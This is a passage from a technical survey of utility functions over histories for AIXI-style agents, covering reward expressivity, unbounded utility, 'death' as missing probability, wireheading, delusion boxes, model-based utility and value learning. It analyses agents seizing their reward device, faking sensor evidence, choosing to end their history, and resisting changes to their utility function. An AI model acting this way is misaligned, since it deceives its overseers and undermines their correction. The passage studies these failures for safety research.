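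The objection also affects the results on self-modification. If U can depend on the agent's changes to its own code, we can define a U that is 1 only on histories in which the agent rewrites itself in the first cycle. An agent with this U rewrites itself at once, because its current utility function favors doing so. Everitt and colleagues rule out such functions by assumption. An agent with a utility function over histories is therefore not guaranteed to keep that function unless we add some condition on what the function values.

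One reply is that the construction works only by copying the whole policy into U, and that saying an agent maximises some U does constrain its behaviour if U has to be simple. Suppose an agent has two actions and two percepts and lives for ten cycles. A deterministic policy has to specify an action for each possible sequence of earlier percepts. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 choices between two actions, so there are 2^1023 policies. Fewer than 2^100 utility functions have a description shorter than 100 bits, and each leads to one policy, given the agent's beliefs and a rule for breaking ties. Requiring the agent to maximise one of these functions therefore leaves at most a fraction 2^(−923) of the policies.

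Requiring a simple utility function still does not exclude every pointless policy. Critics of coherence arguments often bring up a creature that only twitches, and a function that is 1 if every action is a twitch has a very short description. To exclude the creature, we also have to ask whether the function represents its actual preferences. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* similarly argues that whether behaviour is coherent depends on the system's own preferences. A creature that wants food and only twitches fails by its own standard, even though an observer could invent a standard by which it succeeds. A system that already has some goals thus has a reason to pursue them more consistently.

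This reply helps with systems whose preferences we can identify independently of their behaviour, which is difficult for a trained neural network. Dewey's formalism is easier to defend because the agent's designers choose U before the agent acts, rather than inferring a goal from its behaviour. The freedom to choose any function is an advantage for them, but it also means that whether the agent is safe or useful depends entirely on which U they choose.

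### What can a sum of rewards express?

How much of the past a reward can reflect determines whether a utility function over histories can express goals that no reward can. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and possibly on the next state, but on nothing earlier. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In each case they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

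A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions, and the task is to use a different action in each state. Suppose that the states alternate whatever the agent does. Let V_12 be the total reward for taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and define V_21, V_11 and V_22 in the same way. Each total is the sum of one part from the first state and one part from the second, so

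V_12 + V_21 = V_11 + V_22

If V_12 and V_21 both equal the highest possible total, then V_11 and V_22 must equal it too, so any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. A utility function over histories avoids this problem because it can be 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they are the same.

Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are probably stranger than the tasks people care about, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a designer would run into the problem.

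The rewards in AIXI's percepts do not have this limitation, since the environment may calculate them from everything that has happened so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how to turn any utility function over histories into a sum of such rewards. If U also assigns a number to unfinished histories, the reward in cycle k is the change in utility during that cycle:

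r_k = U(a_1 x_1 … a_k x_k) − U(a_1 x_1 … a_{k−1} x_{k−1})

The intermediate terms cancel when we add these rewards, leaving U(h) minus the utility of the empty history, which is the same for every h. For the task of moving in one direction, let U be 1 until the agent first turns and 0 from then on. The reward is then −1 in the cycle when the agent first turns and 0 in every other cycle.

A reward sum can therefore rank histories in any way that U(h) can, but the two values come from different sources. AIXI receives its reward from the environment, so if a device calculated the differences in U and sent them to the agent, the agent would have a reason to take over the device. Dewey's agent calculates U(h) itself, so a false number from outside doesn't affect the result unless U depends on that number. To calculate U(h), the agent needs the complete history, which AIXI has by definition but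 a machine with limited memory may not have.

Bowling and colleagues also identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The preferences must satisfy the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern and one more, which amounts to this: the utility of a history that starts with the step a_1 x_1 and continues as h′ has the form

U(a_1 x_1 h′) = r(a_1, x_1) + γ(a_1, x_1) × U(h′)

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. The first step can reduce the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but can never reverse it. The grid task needs a reversal. After a step north, continuing north is better than continuing east, and after a step east it is worse.

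Utility functions over histories cannot express every goal either. Abel and colleagues give an example in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so no U can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because they take goals to be about what happens. They also discuss goals that limit an average, such as making as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected safety score at or above zero. Suppose that plan A makes 1 delivery with a safety score of 0, plan B makes 3 with a score of −1, and plan C makes none with a score of 1. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But if a fair coin decides between each of these plans and C, the preference reverses. The mixture of B and C has an average score of 0, which is allowed, and makes 1.5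 deliveries on average, while the mixture of A and C makes only 0.5. Expected utility cannot produce this reversal, because mixing in C halves each plan's expected utility and adds the same amount to both.

Designers who want such goals have to give up at least one of the conditions for expected utility. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, and Bowling and colleagues note that this gain requires giving up one of those conditions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares other ways of stating objectives, including long-run average reward and a logic for statements about time, and finds several that can each express rankings of policies that the others cannot. It leaves open how much harder a more expressive objective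 is to optimise.

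## When does a utility function over histories pick out a best action?

Dewey's rule picks out a best action only if every action has an expected utility and one of these is the highest. Both conditions hold for an agent that lives for a known number m of cycles and has finitely many possible actions and percepts, as long as the probabilities of its histories add up to 1.

However, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that a fixed lifespan is inconvenient because the designers have to know it beforehand. If the agent may run forever, a complete history h is an infinite sequence and there are infinitely many policies, so there may be no best one.

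### Unbounded utility

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of trees a satellite will report a year from now, and this number has no upper limit. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent with a prior like AIXI's cannot use such a utility function to compare policies.

He assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. Weights based on program length meet this condition. The utility function U must depend only on the percepts, and for any number N, a program must be able to find a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least N. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If U also has no lower limit in the same sense, the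 expected utility of every policy is undefined.

Expected utility is the sum, over all environments, of each environment's probability times the utility it leads to. Short programs can describe enormous numbers. For example, the seven characters 9^(9^9) stand for a number with more than 369 million digits. At 8 bits per character, adding them to a program takes 56 bits, which divides the program's weight by 2^56, a number with only 17 digits. An environment in which the satellite reports 9^(9^9) trees therefore contributes far more to the sum than any environment with an ordinary forest.

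De Blanc proves this using B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. For each program that prints a number N, de Blanc constructs an environment that repeats the percepts received so far and then supplies percepts worth at least N. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, whereas B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. Infinitely many of the environments therefore contribute at least 1 to the expected utility sum, so it does not converge. More experience does not change this, because the environments agree with everything the agent has observed. Changing the policy does not change it either, because the environments produce the same percepts whatever the agent does.

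Expected utility can fail to be finite even when an agent makes only one choice. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that if the environment may return any whole number, a computable utility function has a finite expected value only if it is bounded.

One way to keep expected utility finite is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For instance, if the utility of a percept sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, high utilities require long programs, whose low probability keeps the sum finite. De Blanc also considers excluding some computable environments, but suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded U. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, every expected utility does too. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* correctly objects that unbounded utilities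 are acceptable if extremely good and bad events are improbable enough, but a prior like AIXI's does not meet that condition.

Bounding the utility function affects which gambles the robot accepts. If U = n/(n + 100), where n is the number of trees, 100 trees have a utility of 0.5, and utility stays below 1 however many trees there are. The robot then prefers 100 trees for certain to a 49% chance of any larger number and no trees otherwise. Designers who choose a bound must decide at what scale the robot should stop taking such gambles.

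### Utility that rewards endless waiting

A bounded utility function can still leave the agent without a best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its utility depends only on when it first takes action 1. Doing so in cycle k gives a utility of 1 − 1/k, and never doing so gives 0. Delaying action 1 by another cycle always gives a higher utility, so no policy is optimal. An agent that always compares taking action 1 now with the best it could get by waiting will wait forever and get 0.

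The agent could settle for a policy that comes within 0.01 of the upper limit, such as acting in cycle 100, but it would have to stick to that plan. If it replanned in every cycle, it could choose a later cycle each time and again never act.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring U to be continuous. This means that for any history and any tolerance, there is a number n such that all histories with the same first n cycles have utilities within that tolerance of each other. The condition fails for the history in which the agent waits forever. Its utility is 0, but for every n, some histories that begin with n cycles of waiting have utilities close to 1.

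If U is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts, an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter rely on an argument similar to one by Lattimore and Hutter. The outline starts with a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the upper limit. Since there are finitely many possible first actions, infinitely many of these policies begin with the same one. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after each possible first percept, and so on for every later cycle. These shared choices define a limiting policy. It agrees, for as many cycles as we like, with policies whose expected utilities are as close to the upper limit as we like. By continuity, later cycles hardly affect the utility, so the limiting policy reaches the upper limit. In the waiting example, the policies "act in cycle k" have "never act" as their limiting policy, and the argument fails only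 at the step that uses continuity.

A similar argument shows that with finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous U is bounded, so continuity also prevents de Blanc's problem. But a best policy can exist without continuity. Suppose U is 1 if the agent never breaks a promise and 0 if it ever does. This U is not continuous, because the agent might always break a promise later, but if the agent can keep its promises, its best policy is to keep them.

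A sum of discounted rewards is continuous if the weights on later rewards shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. In an example much like the waiting one, Lattimore and Hutter let an agent collect (t + 1)/(t + 2) after waiting t cycles. If each cycle of waiting reduces the value by 10%, waiting one cycle is worth 0.600, two cycles 0.608 and three cycles 0.583, so the agent waits two cycles and then acts. But the agent has to keep the same weights as it ages. An agent that always looks exactly two cycles ahead plans in every cycle to act in the next one, so it never acts.

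Alex Mennen informally proposed a version of AIXI with a general utility function in 2012, and Wyeth and Hutter cite his proposal among earlier suggestions. Their own agent, utility-based AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and maximises the expected value of any continuous utility function U. They also had to decide what value U should take when a history breaks off.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

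AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and some programs print a few percepts and then halt, or run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI cannot remove them from its list. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, even for an agent with a finite life. The missing probability, which the technical literature calls semimeasure loss, is

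missing probability = 1 − Σ_{x_k} P(x_k | history so far, a_k)

Suppose that a program with weight 0.5 predicts the percept 1, a program with weight 0.3 predicts the percept 0, and a program with weight 0.2 prints nothing more. Then 0.2 of the probability is missing. To calculate an expected utility, the agent has to give this 0.2 some value.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy picks an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever.

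Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle k has weight 2^(−k). Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a probability of 2^(−k) of still receiving its reward in cycle k, so this policy is worth

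2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

and the safe policy is better.

This ranking depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the safe policy is worth −1 and the risky one is worth 0, so the agent prefers the risky one. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it lowers the value of living while the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove two such results for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can.

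Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, however dangerous its environment is. The agent never observes its own death, and each percept it receives is evidence against the programs that predicted its death. The missing probability therefore tends to 0 along the history the agent experiences, though it may stay high for actions the agent has not taken.

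### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop printing at the points where the agent would die. They suggest that the missing probability could equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. The agent's beliefs then allow every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability the agent gives it. In the example with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the percept 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

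To choose an action, the agent must reduce this set to a single number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a bounded U, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Suppose percept 1 has a utility of 10 and percept 0 has a utility of 4. In the worst case, all the missing probability goes to percept 0, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

The integral gives the same number without a search through the set. It adds up the probability the agent assigns to a utility of at least b, over all levels b. This probability is 1 for levels up to 4, because both percepts give a utility of at least 4, and 0.5 for levels between 4 and 10. The total is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.

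Economists use this integral to describe choices between bets with unknown odds. The lecture notes *Choquet Integral* give an example in which a ball is red with probability 1/3 and otherwise green or blue, in unknown proportions. If bets are compared by their worst cases, red is better than green, because green may never win. "Green or blue" is also better than "red or blue", because it wins with probability 2/3, while "red or blue" may win with a probability of only 1/3. No single distribution produces both preferences, since the first requires the probability of green to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler studied the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case under the name maxmin expected utility.

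If all rewards are at least 0 and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation of a history is zero reward forever. Death and worst-case ignorance then give the same value. In the two-action example, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the Choquet value of the risky policy is therefore higher than 2/3. The interaction ends in cycle k with probability 2^(−k), and a reward of 1 from then on is worth 2^(1−k), so the missing probability adds 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. This makes the risky policy worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

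The table adds a further option, Solomonoff's normalisation, which scales up the probabilities of the predicted percepts until they add up to 1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Worst case, if a reward of 0 is possible | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Worst case, if rewards are only 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | Risky |

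The worst-case rule can thus make an agent bolder, because the worst reward it considers possible may still be better than death. The rule also has the advantage of not depending on where the reward scale puts zero. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the worst-case value of both policies by 2 and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent has no reason to end its history to escape negative rewards.

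Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, since the missing probability could just as well go to the best continuation. One reason for some pessimism is that an agent cannot steer towards outcomes it has no predictions about, so those outcomes will probably be worse than the ones it plans for. But this suggests assuming an average outcome, not the worst one. The Choquet value is also easier to approximate by computer in some cases, but that does not make it the right value. In *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), a post about the paper, Wyeth calls the result one line of evidence that may support pessimism and cautions that the paper lacks complete proofs.

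Wyeth and Hutter also suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation. *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026), which introduces a safety laboratory focused on AIXI, still lists the choice of normalisation as an open question. Wyeth has since proposed a prior with no missing probability. In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026), he converts every program into one that never stops predicting, without changing the programs that already predict forever. An agent with this prior would not have to assign utilities to unfinished histories. The proof has not been peer-reviewed, and the construction adds another candidate for the prior.

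## Can an agent with such a utility function still deceive itself?

Even when a utility function over histories has a best action, that action may be to fake the evidence. For example, a kitchen robot's utility might be the number of cycles in which its camera shows a clean kitchen. The robot can then increase its utility by taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens. The argument from present utility does not rule this out, because the robot leaves U unchanged.

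Dewey answered that tampering with sensors leaves traces in the history. The history contains actions as well as percepts, so it records that the robot fetched a photograph and taped it to its own camera. U can then be designed to give no credit for the clean kitchen in later percepts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of the world they act in, says that wireheading "vanishes" when designers switch from a reward maximiser to Dewey's design, an observation-utility maximiser.

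### What U must already contain

Dewey's answer works for every trick that the designers foresee. Suppose they write a rule that assigns no utility to percepts received after the robot covers its lens. The robot could still put a painted screen in front of the worktop, feed a recording into the camera's cable, or persuade a visitor to do either. To discount all such tricks, U must contain a correct theory of what a history implies about the world. In Hay's formula, this theory is P(e | h), the probability of an effect given the history. The designers would have to get it right before the robot has observed anything.

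Small errors in the theory matter because the agent searches for the history with the highest utility. Suppose honest cleaning is worth 90 clean cycles out of a possible 100, and U correctly assigns zero to 999 tricks but wrongly assigns the full 100 to one other. The agent compares all the options and chooses the trick that U overrates.

Some deceptions also leave no trace in the robot's history. If a visitor tapes up the photograph while the robot is recharging, none of the robot's actions record it, and a good enough photograph produces the same percepts as a clean kitchen. The history is then the same whether the kitchen is clean or dirty, so U has to give both cases the same number.

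The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but it still uses the delusion box because Ring and Orseau define its utility as a function of percepts only, g(x_1 … x_k). Only the agent's actions show whether it forged its percepts, and g does not take actions into account. A sequence of percepts therefore has the same utility whether the agent earns it or forges it, whichever g the designers choose.

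This result shows that Dewey's answer works only if U depends on actions. Dewey allows this, so the result does not refute him. Hibbard makes the same point in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Self-delusion is an action, and an agent whose utility function ignores actions cannot count the resulting blindness against self-delusion. But including actions is not enough, since a U that depends on them in the wrong way still rewards forgery.

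### A utility function computed from a learned model

Hibbard's remedy, which he reached partly by introspection, is to have the agent learn the theory. As he wrote his 2012 paper on model-based utility functions, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he judged it from his mental model of the world, not from what he could see. He would therefore avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. A film also shows him things that are not there, but he uses it to update his ideas about a make-believe world.

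A model-based utility function has two steps. In the first, the agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and percepts. AIXI averages over every program that fits its history, whereas Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable program, which may include random steps:

model = arg max_q P(h | q) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q responds to the actions in h with the percepts in h, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight AIXI gives to q. A program one bit longer than another is chosen over it only if it makes the history more than twice as probable as the shorter program does.

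The model has internal states that the agent does not observe. Let z be a history of these hidden states. In the second step, the utility function rates h and z together, and the agent averages over the hidden histories that could lie behind h:

U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, model) × U(h, z)

This is Hay's formula, with the hidden states as the effect and probabilities from a learned model. A robot that has learned how cameras work predicts that, with a photograph of a clean kitchen over its lens, it will see a clean kitchen whether or not the kitchen is clean. Those percepts are then no longer evidence of a clean kitchen, so they do not raise U(h).

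### Hibbard's example with one hidden bit

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples contains a hidden bit s. The environment gives s a new random value every fourth cycle and keeps it fixed in between. The agent's percept is also one bit, normally equal to s. The agent predicts the next value of s, and it has a small delusion box, a switch that replaces its percept with any bit it chooses.

The agent explores during a training period. If it turns the box's switch on for a cycle or two and then off again, the percept returns to its earlier value. Something other than the percept must have stored that value, so the agent learns that its model needs a hidden variable for what is behind the box.

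After training, the agent adopts its permanent utility function, which is 1 when its prediction matches "the environment variable that is observed". In the learned model, that variable is s. With the switch off, the agent predicts s correctly in three cycles out of four and has a 50% chance of being right in the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the switch always on, it never sees s, so its average falls to 0.5. For comparison, the table also includes a utility function that rewards matching the percept, which the agent can forge.

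| Utility is 1 when the prediction matches | Switch off | Switch always on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next percept | 0.875 | 1 | On |
| The next value of s in the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 | Off |

The model-based agent leaves the switch off only because it predicts worse when it cannot observe the environment. It needs to observe s only once every four cycles, right after the random draw, so it could fake its percepts in the other three without loss. Hibbard acknowledges that, more generally, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment can predict everything without looking, and a model-based utility function then gives it no further reason to look. It has no reason to fake its percepts either, since false percepts do not raise its utility.

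In his other example, the hidden state follows a fixed sequence but has a 1% chance of being disturbed in each cycle, so predictions from old observations become steadily less reliable. After 69 cycles without looking, the probability that nothing has disturbed the sequence is 0.99^69, or about one half. The agent therefore has a reason to keep observing for as long as it lives.

### Matching the utility function to the model

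Hibbard notes that he argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The remedy also requires the designers to define U before the agent has learned the model that U refers to. They must describe what they care about in specifications, such as texts, images or recordings, which an algorithm later matches to structures in the model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. For this to work, the algorithm must be able to recognise both John Smith and his health in the model.

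A specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails, or keeps learning and may find a match later. It may also match several things. Hibbard therefore does not expect the method to work in arbitrary environments, but he thinks it should work in the physical world, because designers know roughly what it contains.

A wrong match could be worse than none. A good model of the kitchen and the camera has one variable for the kitchen's state and another for the picture. If the designers use a set of photographs to specify what a clean kitchen is, the picture variable may fit them better. The robot's utility then depends on what the camera shows, and it tapes up the photograph after all. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes this risk for systems that plan with powerful learned models. Such a system may choose actions that it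 predicts will look good, with no way to distinguish good outcomes from ones in which something corrupted the measurements.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures first. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about errors that lead to wrong predictions, because experience tends to correct them. But the agent selects its model for how well it predicts percepts, and a model can predict every percept correctly while U refers to the wrong part of it, so no failed prediction would reveal the mistake.

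A theorem reported in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives some reason to think that the right variable will at least be in the model. It concerns agents that still do well after somebody changes one mechanism in their environment, unlike a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If an agent's expected utility is within δ of the best it could achieve after every such change, then for almost all environments that meet certain regularity conditions, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything that bears on its utility. The model is exact when δ is 0. A robot that could keep a kitchen clean however people rearranged its cameras would therefore have to distinguish the kitchen from the camera image. However, the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given and assumes that the agent already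 succeeds by it, so designers who have yet to attach a utility function to a model still have to identify which part of the model represents the kitchen.

### Utility over possible worlds

Hibbard's agent relies on one model, even if a rival is almost as probable. An agent can instead keep all the candidates and apply its utility function to possible worlds. A possible world w is a complete way things could be, including what the agent never observes. In AIXI's setting, an environment program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the program writes on the work tape that the agent cannot read. The agent then takes the action

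a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_w P(w | history so far, a_k) × U(w)

with P(w | history so far, a_k) taking into account the policy that the agent will follow later.

This matters when two worlds produce the same history. Suppose a robot's camera shows a clean kitchen. The robot assigns probability 0.95 to the kitchen being clean and 0.05 to it being dirty, with a visitor having taped a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens. Utility is 1 if the kitchen is clean at the end of the day and 0 otherwise. The robot can inspect the lens, which takes time and lowers utility by 0.02, and clean the kitchen if it finds a photograph. Not inspecting has an expected utility of 0.95 and inspecting has 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the robot inspects. A robot that values only what its camera shows would get 1 without inspecting and 0.98 with inspecting, so it would not inspect.

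Utility over worlds does not make new behaviour possible, though. For any given prior, we can define

U(h) = Σ_w P(w | h) × U(w)

and an agent that maximises this function of histories ranks its actions in the same way. The two versions differ in what the designers must write. With U(w), they specify only what matters, and the agent's beliefs supply the theory of evidence. With U(h), they have to work out that theory themselves, and to do so again if they change the agent's prior.

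By the argument from present utility, an agent with the right U(w) has no reason to deceive itself, but it can still hold false beliefs, some of which it can never correct. If two worlds would produce the same percepts whatever the agent did, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number in every cycle, so the ratio between them never changes. In AIXI's prior, a world whose program is 5 bits longer starts with 1/32 of the other's weight and stays at that proportion. If U assigns different utilities to two such worlds, the agent's choices depend on the lengths of their programs.

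U(w) is also hard to write. An environment program can represent a kitchen in any way, or predict the camera's pictures without representing a kitchen. The designers need a function that returns the right utility for any program, including programs they would not understand.

### When the model lacks the concepts

Because the possible sequences of actions and percepts are fixed in advance, a utility function over histories stays well defined however much the agent learns. A utility function that refers to the contents of a model can become undefined when the agent changes its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms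 are not basic or even clearly defined objects, the function may refer to nothing in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the states and objects that a model contains.

An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its percepts, as AIXI does with its reward. De Blanc rejects this because it invites wireheading, and proposes translating the utility function instead. His method looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state s′ is the average

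U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) × U_old(s)

To choose φ, de Blanc also constructs a map in the other direction. He translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. This result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for percepts. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total discrepancy.

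He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth cell with the old third. It divided the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The translated utility function is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

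This case is easy because the agent can see the right end, so a utility function over percepts would have given the same result. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the translated function would give 1 to the second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it's not obvious that the designers would want that. De Blanc observes that a state translated into the other model and back nearly returns to where it started. This holds for the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only about 28% of the time. He describes the method as ad hoc and as requiring too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

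*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition of a translation. An ontology there is a function that describes each history by a list of numbers, its features. If f(h) is the old list and g(h) the new one, a linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ for which

Ψ(g(h)) = f(h) for every history h.

Suppose the old ontology has one feature, the average temperature of a room, and the new one has the temperatures of three equal parts of the room. Ψ then takes the average of the three, and any utility function of the old feature carries over without loss. Translation is impossible if two histories differ in average temperature but have the same new features, because no map, linear or otherwise, can recover the difference. De Blanc's method would still return its best approximation, so the agent would need a separate check to find out that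 its goal could not be expressed in the new features.

Another approach is to form the concepts first and then write the goal in them. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* divides the work between two agents. The first learns a model and reports it without acting in the world, and the designers use that model to define the second agent's utility function. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that works in a similar order. It was built for the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which the player has to discover both the goal and what its actions do. The system builds its own list of objects, properties and relations, and writes candidate goals and a reward program alongside it. The goal refers to concepts in the model, so it needs less translation. But the system guesses the goal of a game, whereas designers who already have a goal would still have to check that the program expresses it.

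Checking which structure in the learned model the specification has matched may be the hardest part. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) contrasts the self-driving cars of the time, whose model of the road was built mostly by engineers, with a future system whose learned model of society no human could understand. He concludes that people could not build detailed safeguards into such a system. The same difficulty would prevent them from checking what their specification had matched.

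*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses no separate utility function. It derives value from the world-model, measuring how a change in the model affects the agent's observable influence over the world. This measure adapts whenever the agent's abstractions change, so no utility function has to be translated into the new abstractions. However, designers can no longer choose the agent's goal. An agent that values its own influence has no more reason to clean a kitchen than one that values only knowledge, and it may have more reason to resist the people around it.

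An agent in an ontological crisis also has to decide whether to act at once or work out its values first. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend a standard theory of rational choice to agents that can refine their values, and prove that under broad conditions pausing to refine them has strictly positive expected utility. This gives the agent a reason to look for a translation, but no way to tell which one is right.

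U comes from matching the designers' specifications to the agent's model, so a better model may yield a different U. A realistic agent may resist this change, as it would resist any other replacement of U. In his book, Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the utility function and its definition, and proposes that the agent also model itself so that it can take such changes into account.

All of these methods require someone to supply a utility function or specification. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this requirement the main drawback of agents that value the state of their environment. It describes value learning as an attempt to keep those agents' advantages while treating the true utility function as unknown.

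## How does an agent choose when it does not know which utility function is right?

The designers of a household robot may be able to list several plausible utility functions without trusting any single one. Perhaps the owners care most about a clean kitchen, or perhaps about quiet evenings. Dewey proposed giving the agent the whole list, "a pool of possible utility functions", along with a rule that gives each one a probability for any interaction history. The online forum LessWrong quotes his description in its overview of value learning.

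### Dewey's rule

An agent of this kind is a value learner. In cycle k it takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_h P(h | history so far, a_k) × Σ_U U(h) × P(U | h)

The outer sum is the same as in the rule for an observation-utility maximiser. The inner sum replaces the single number U(h) and runs over the candidate utility functions. It weights each candidate's score U(h) by P(U | h), the probability that this candidate is the right one, given everything that happens in h. These probabilities add up to 1 for each history, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the candidates' scores.

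The agent scores each possible future by averaging the candidate utility functions, weighted by the probabilities it would assign them at the end of that future. Suppose the robot vacuums every evening, which scores 10 if the owners want cleanliness and 2 if they want quiet. If nobody comments, both probabilities stay at 0.5 and the future scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If the owners complain about the noise, the probability of "quiet" might rise to 0.9, and the same vacuuming scores only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

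The formula takes P(U | h) as given, so the designers still have to decide what counts as evidence about values. They also have to make the pool of utility functions wide enough, because a function outside the pool has probability zero whatever the agent observes, and the agent will never act on it.

### The same rule over possible worlds

Armstrong states the rule for possible worlds instead of histories:

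a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_w P(w | history so far, a_k) × Σ_U U(w) × P(C(U) | w)

Here C(U) is the claim that U is the right utility function, meaning that it meets the value criterion. For example, the criterion might be that U describes what the owners would choose after careful thought. The probability applies to C(U) rather than to U because a utility function is not itself true or false. Armstrong intends "correct" to describe how the agent works, not to make a claim about morality. An agent could have any criterion, and it would follow that criterion even if it conflicted with a true morality.

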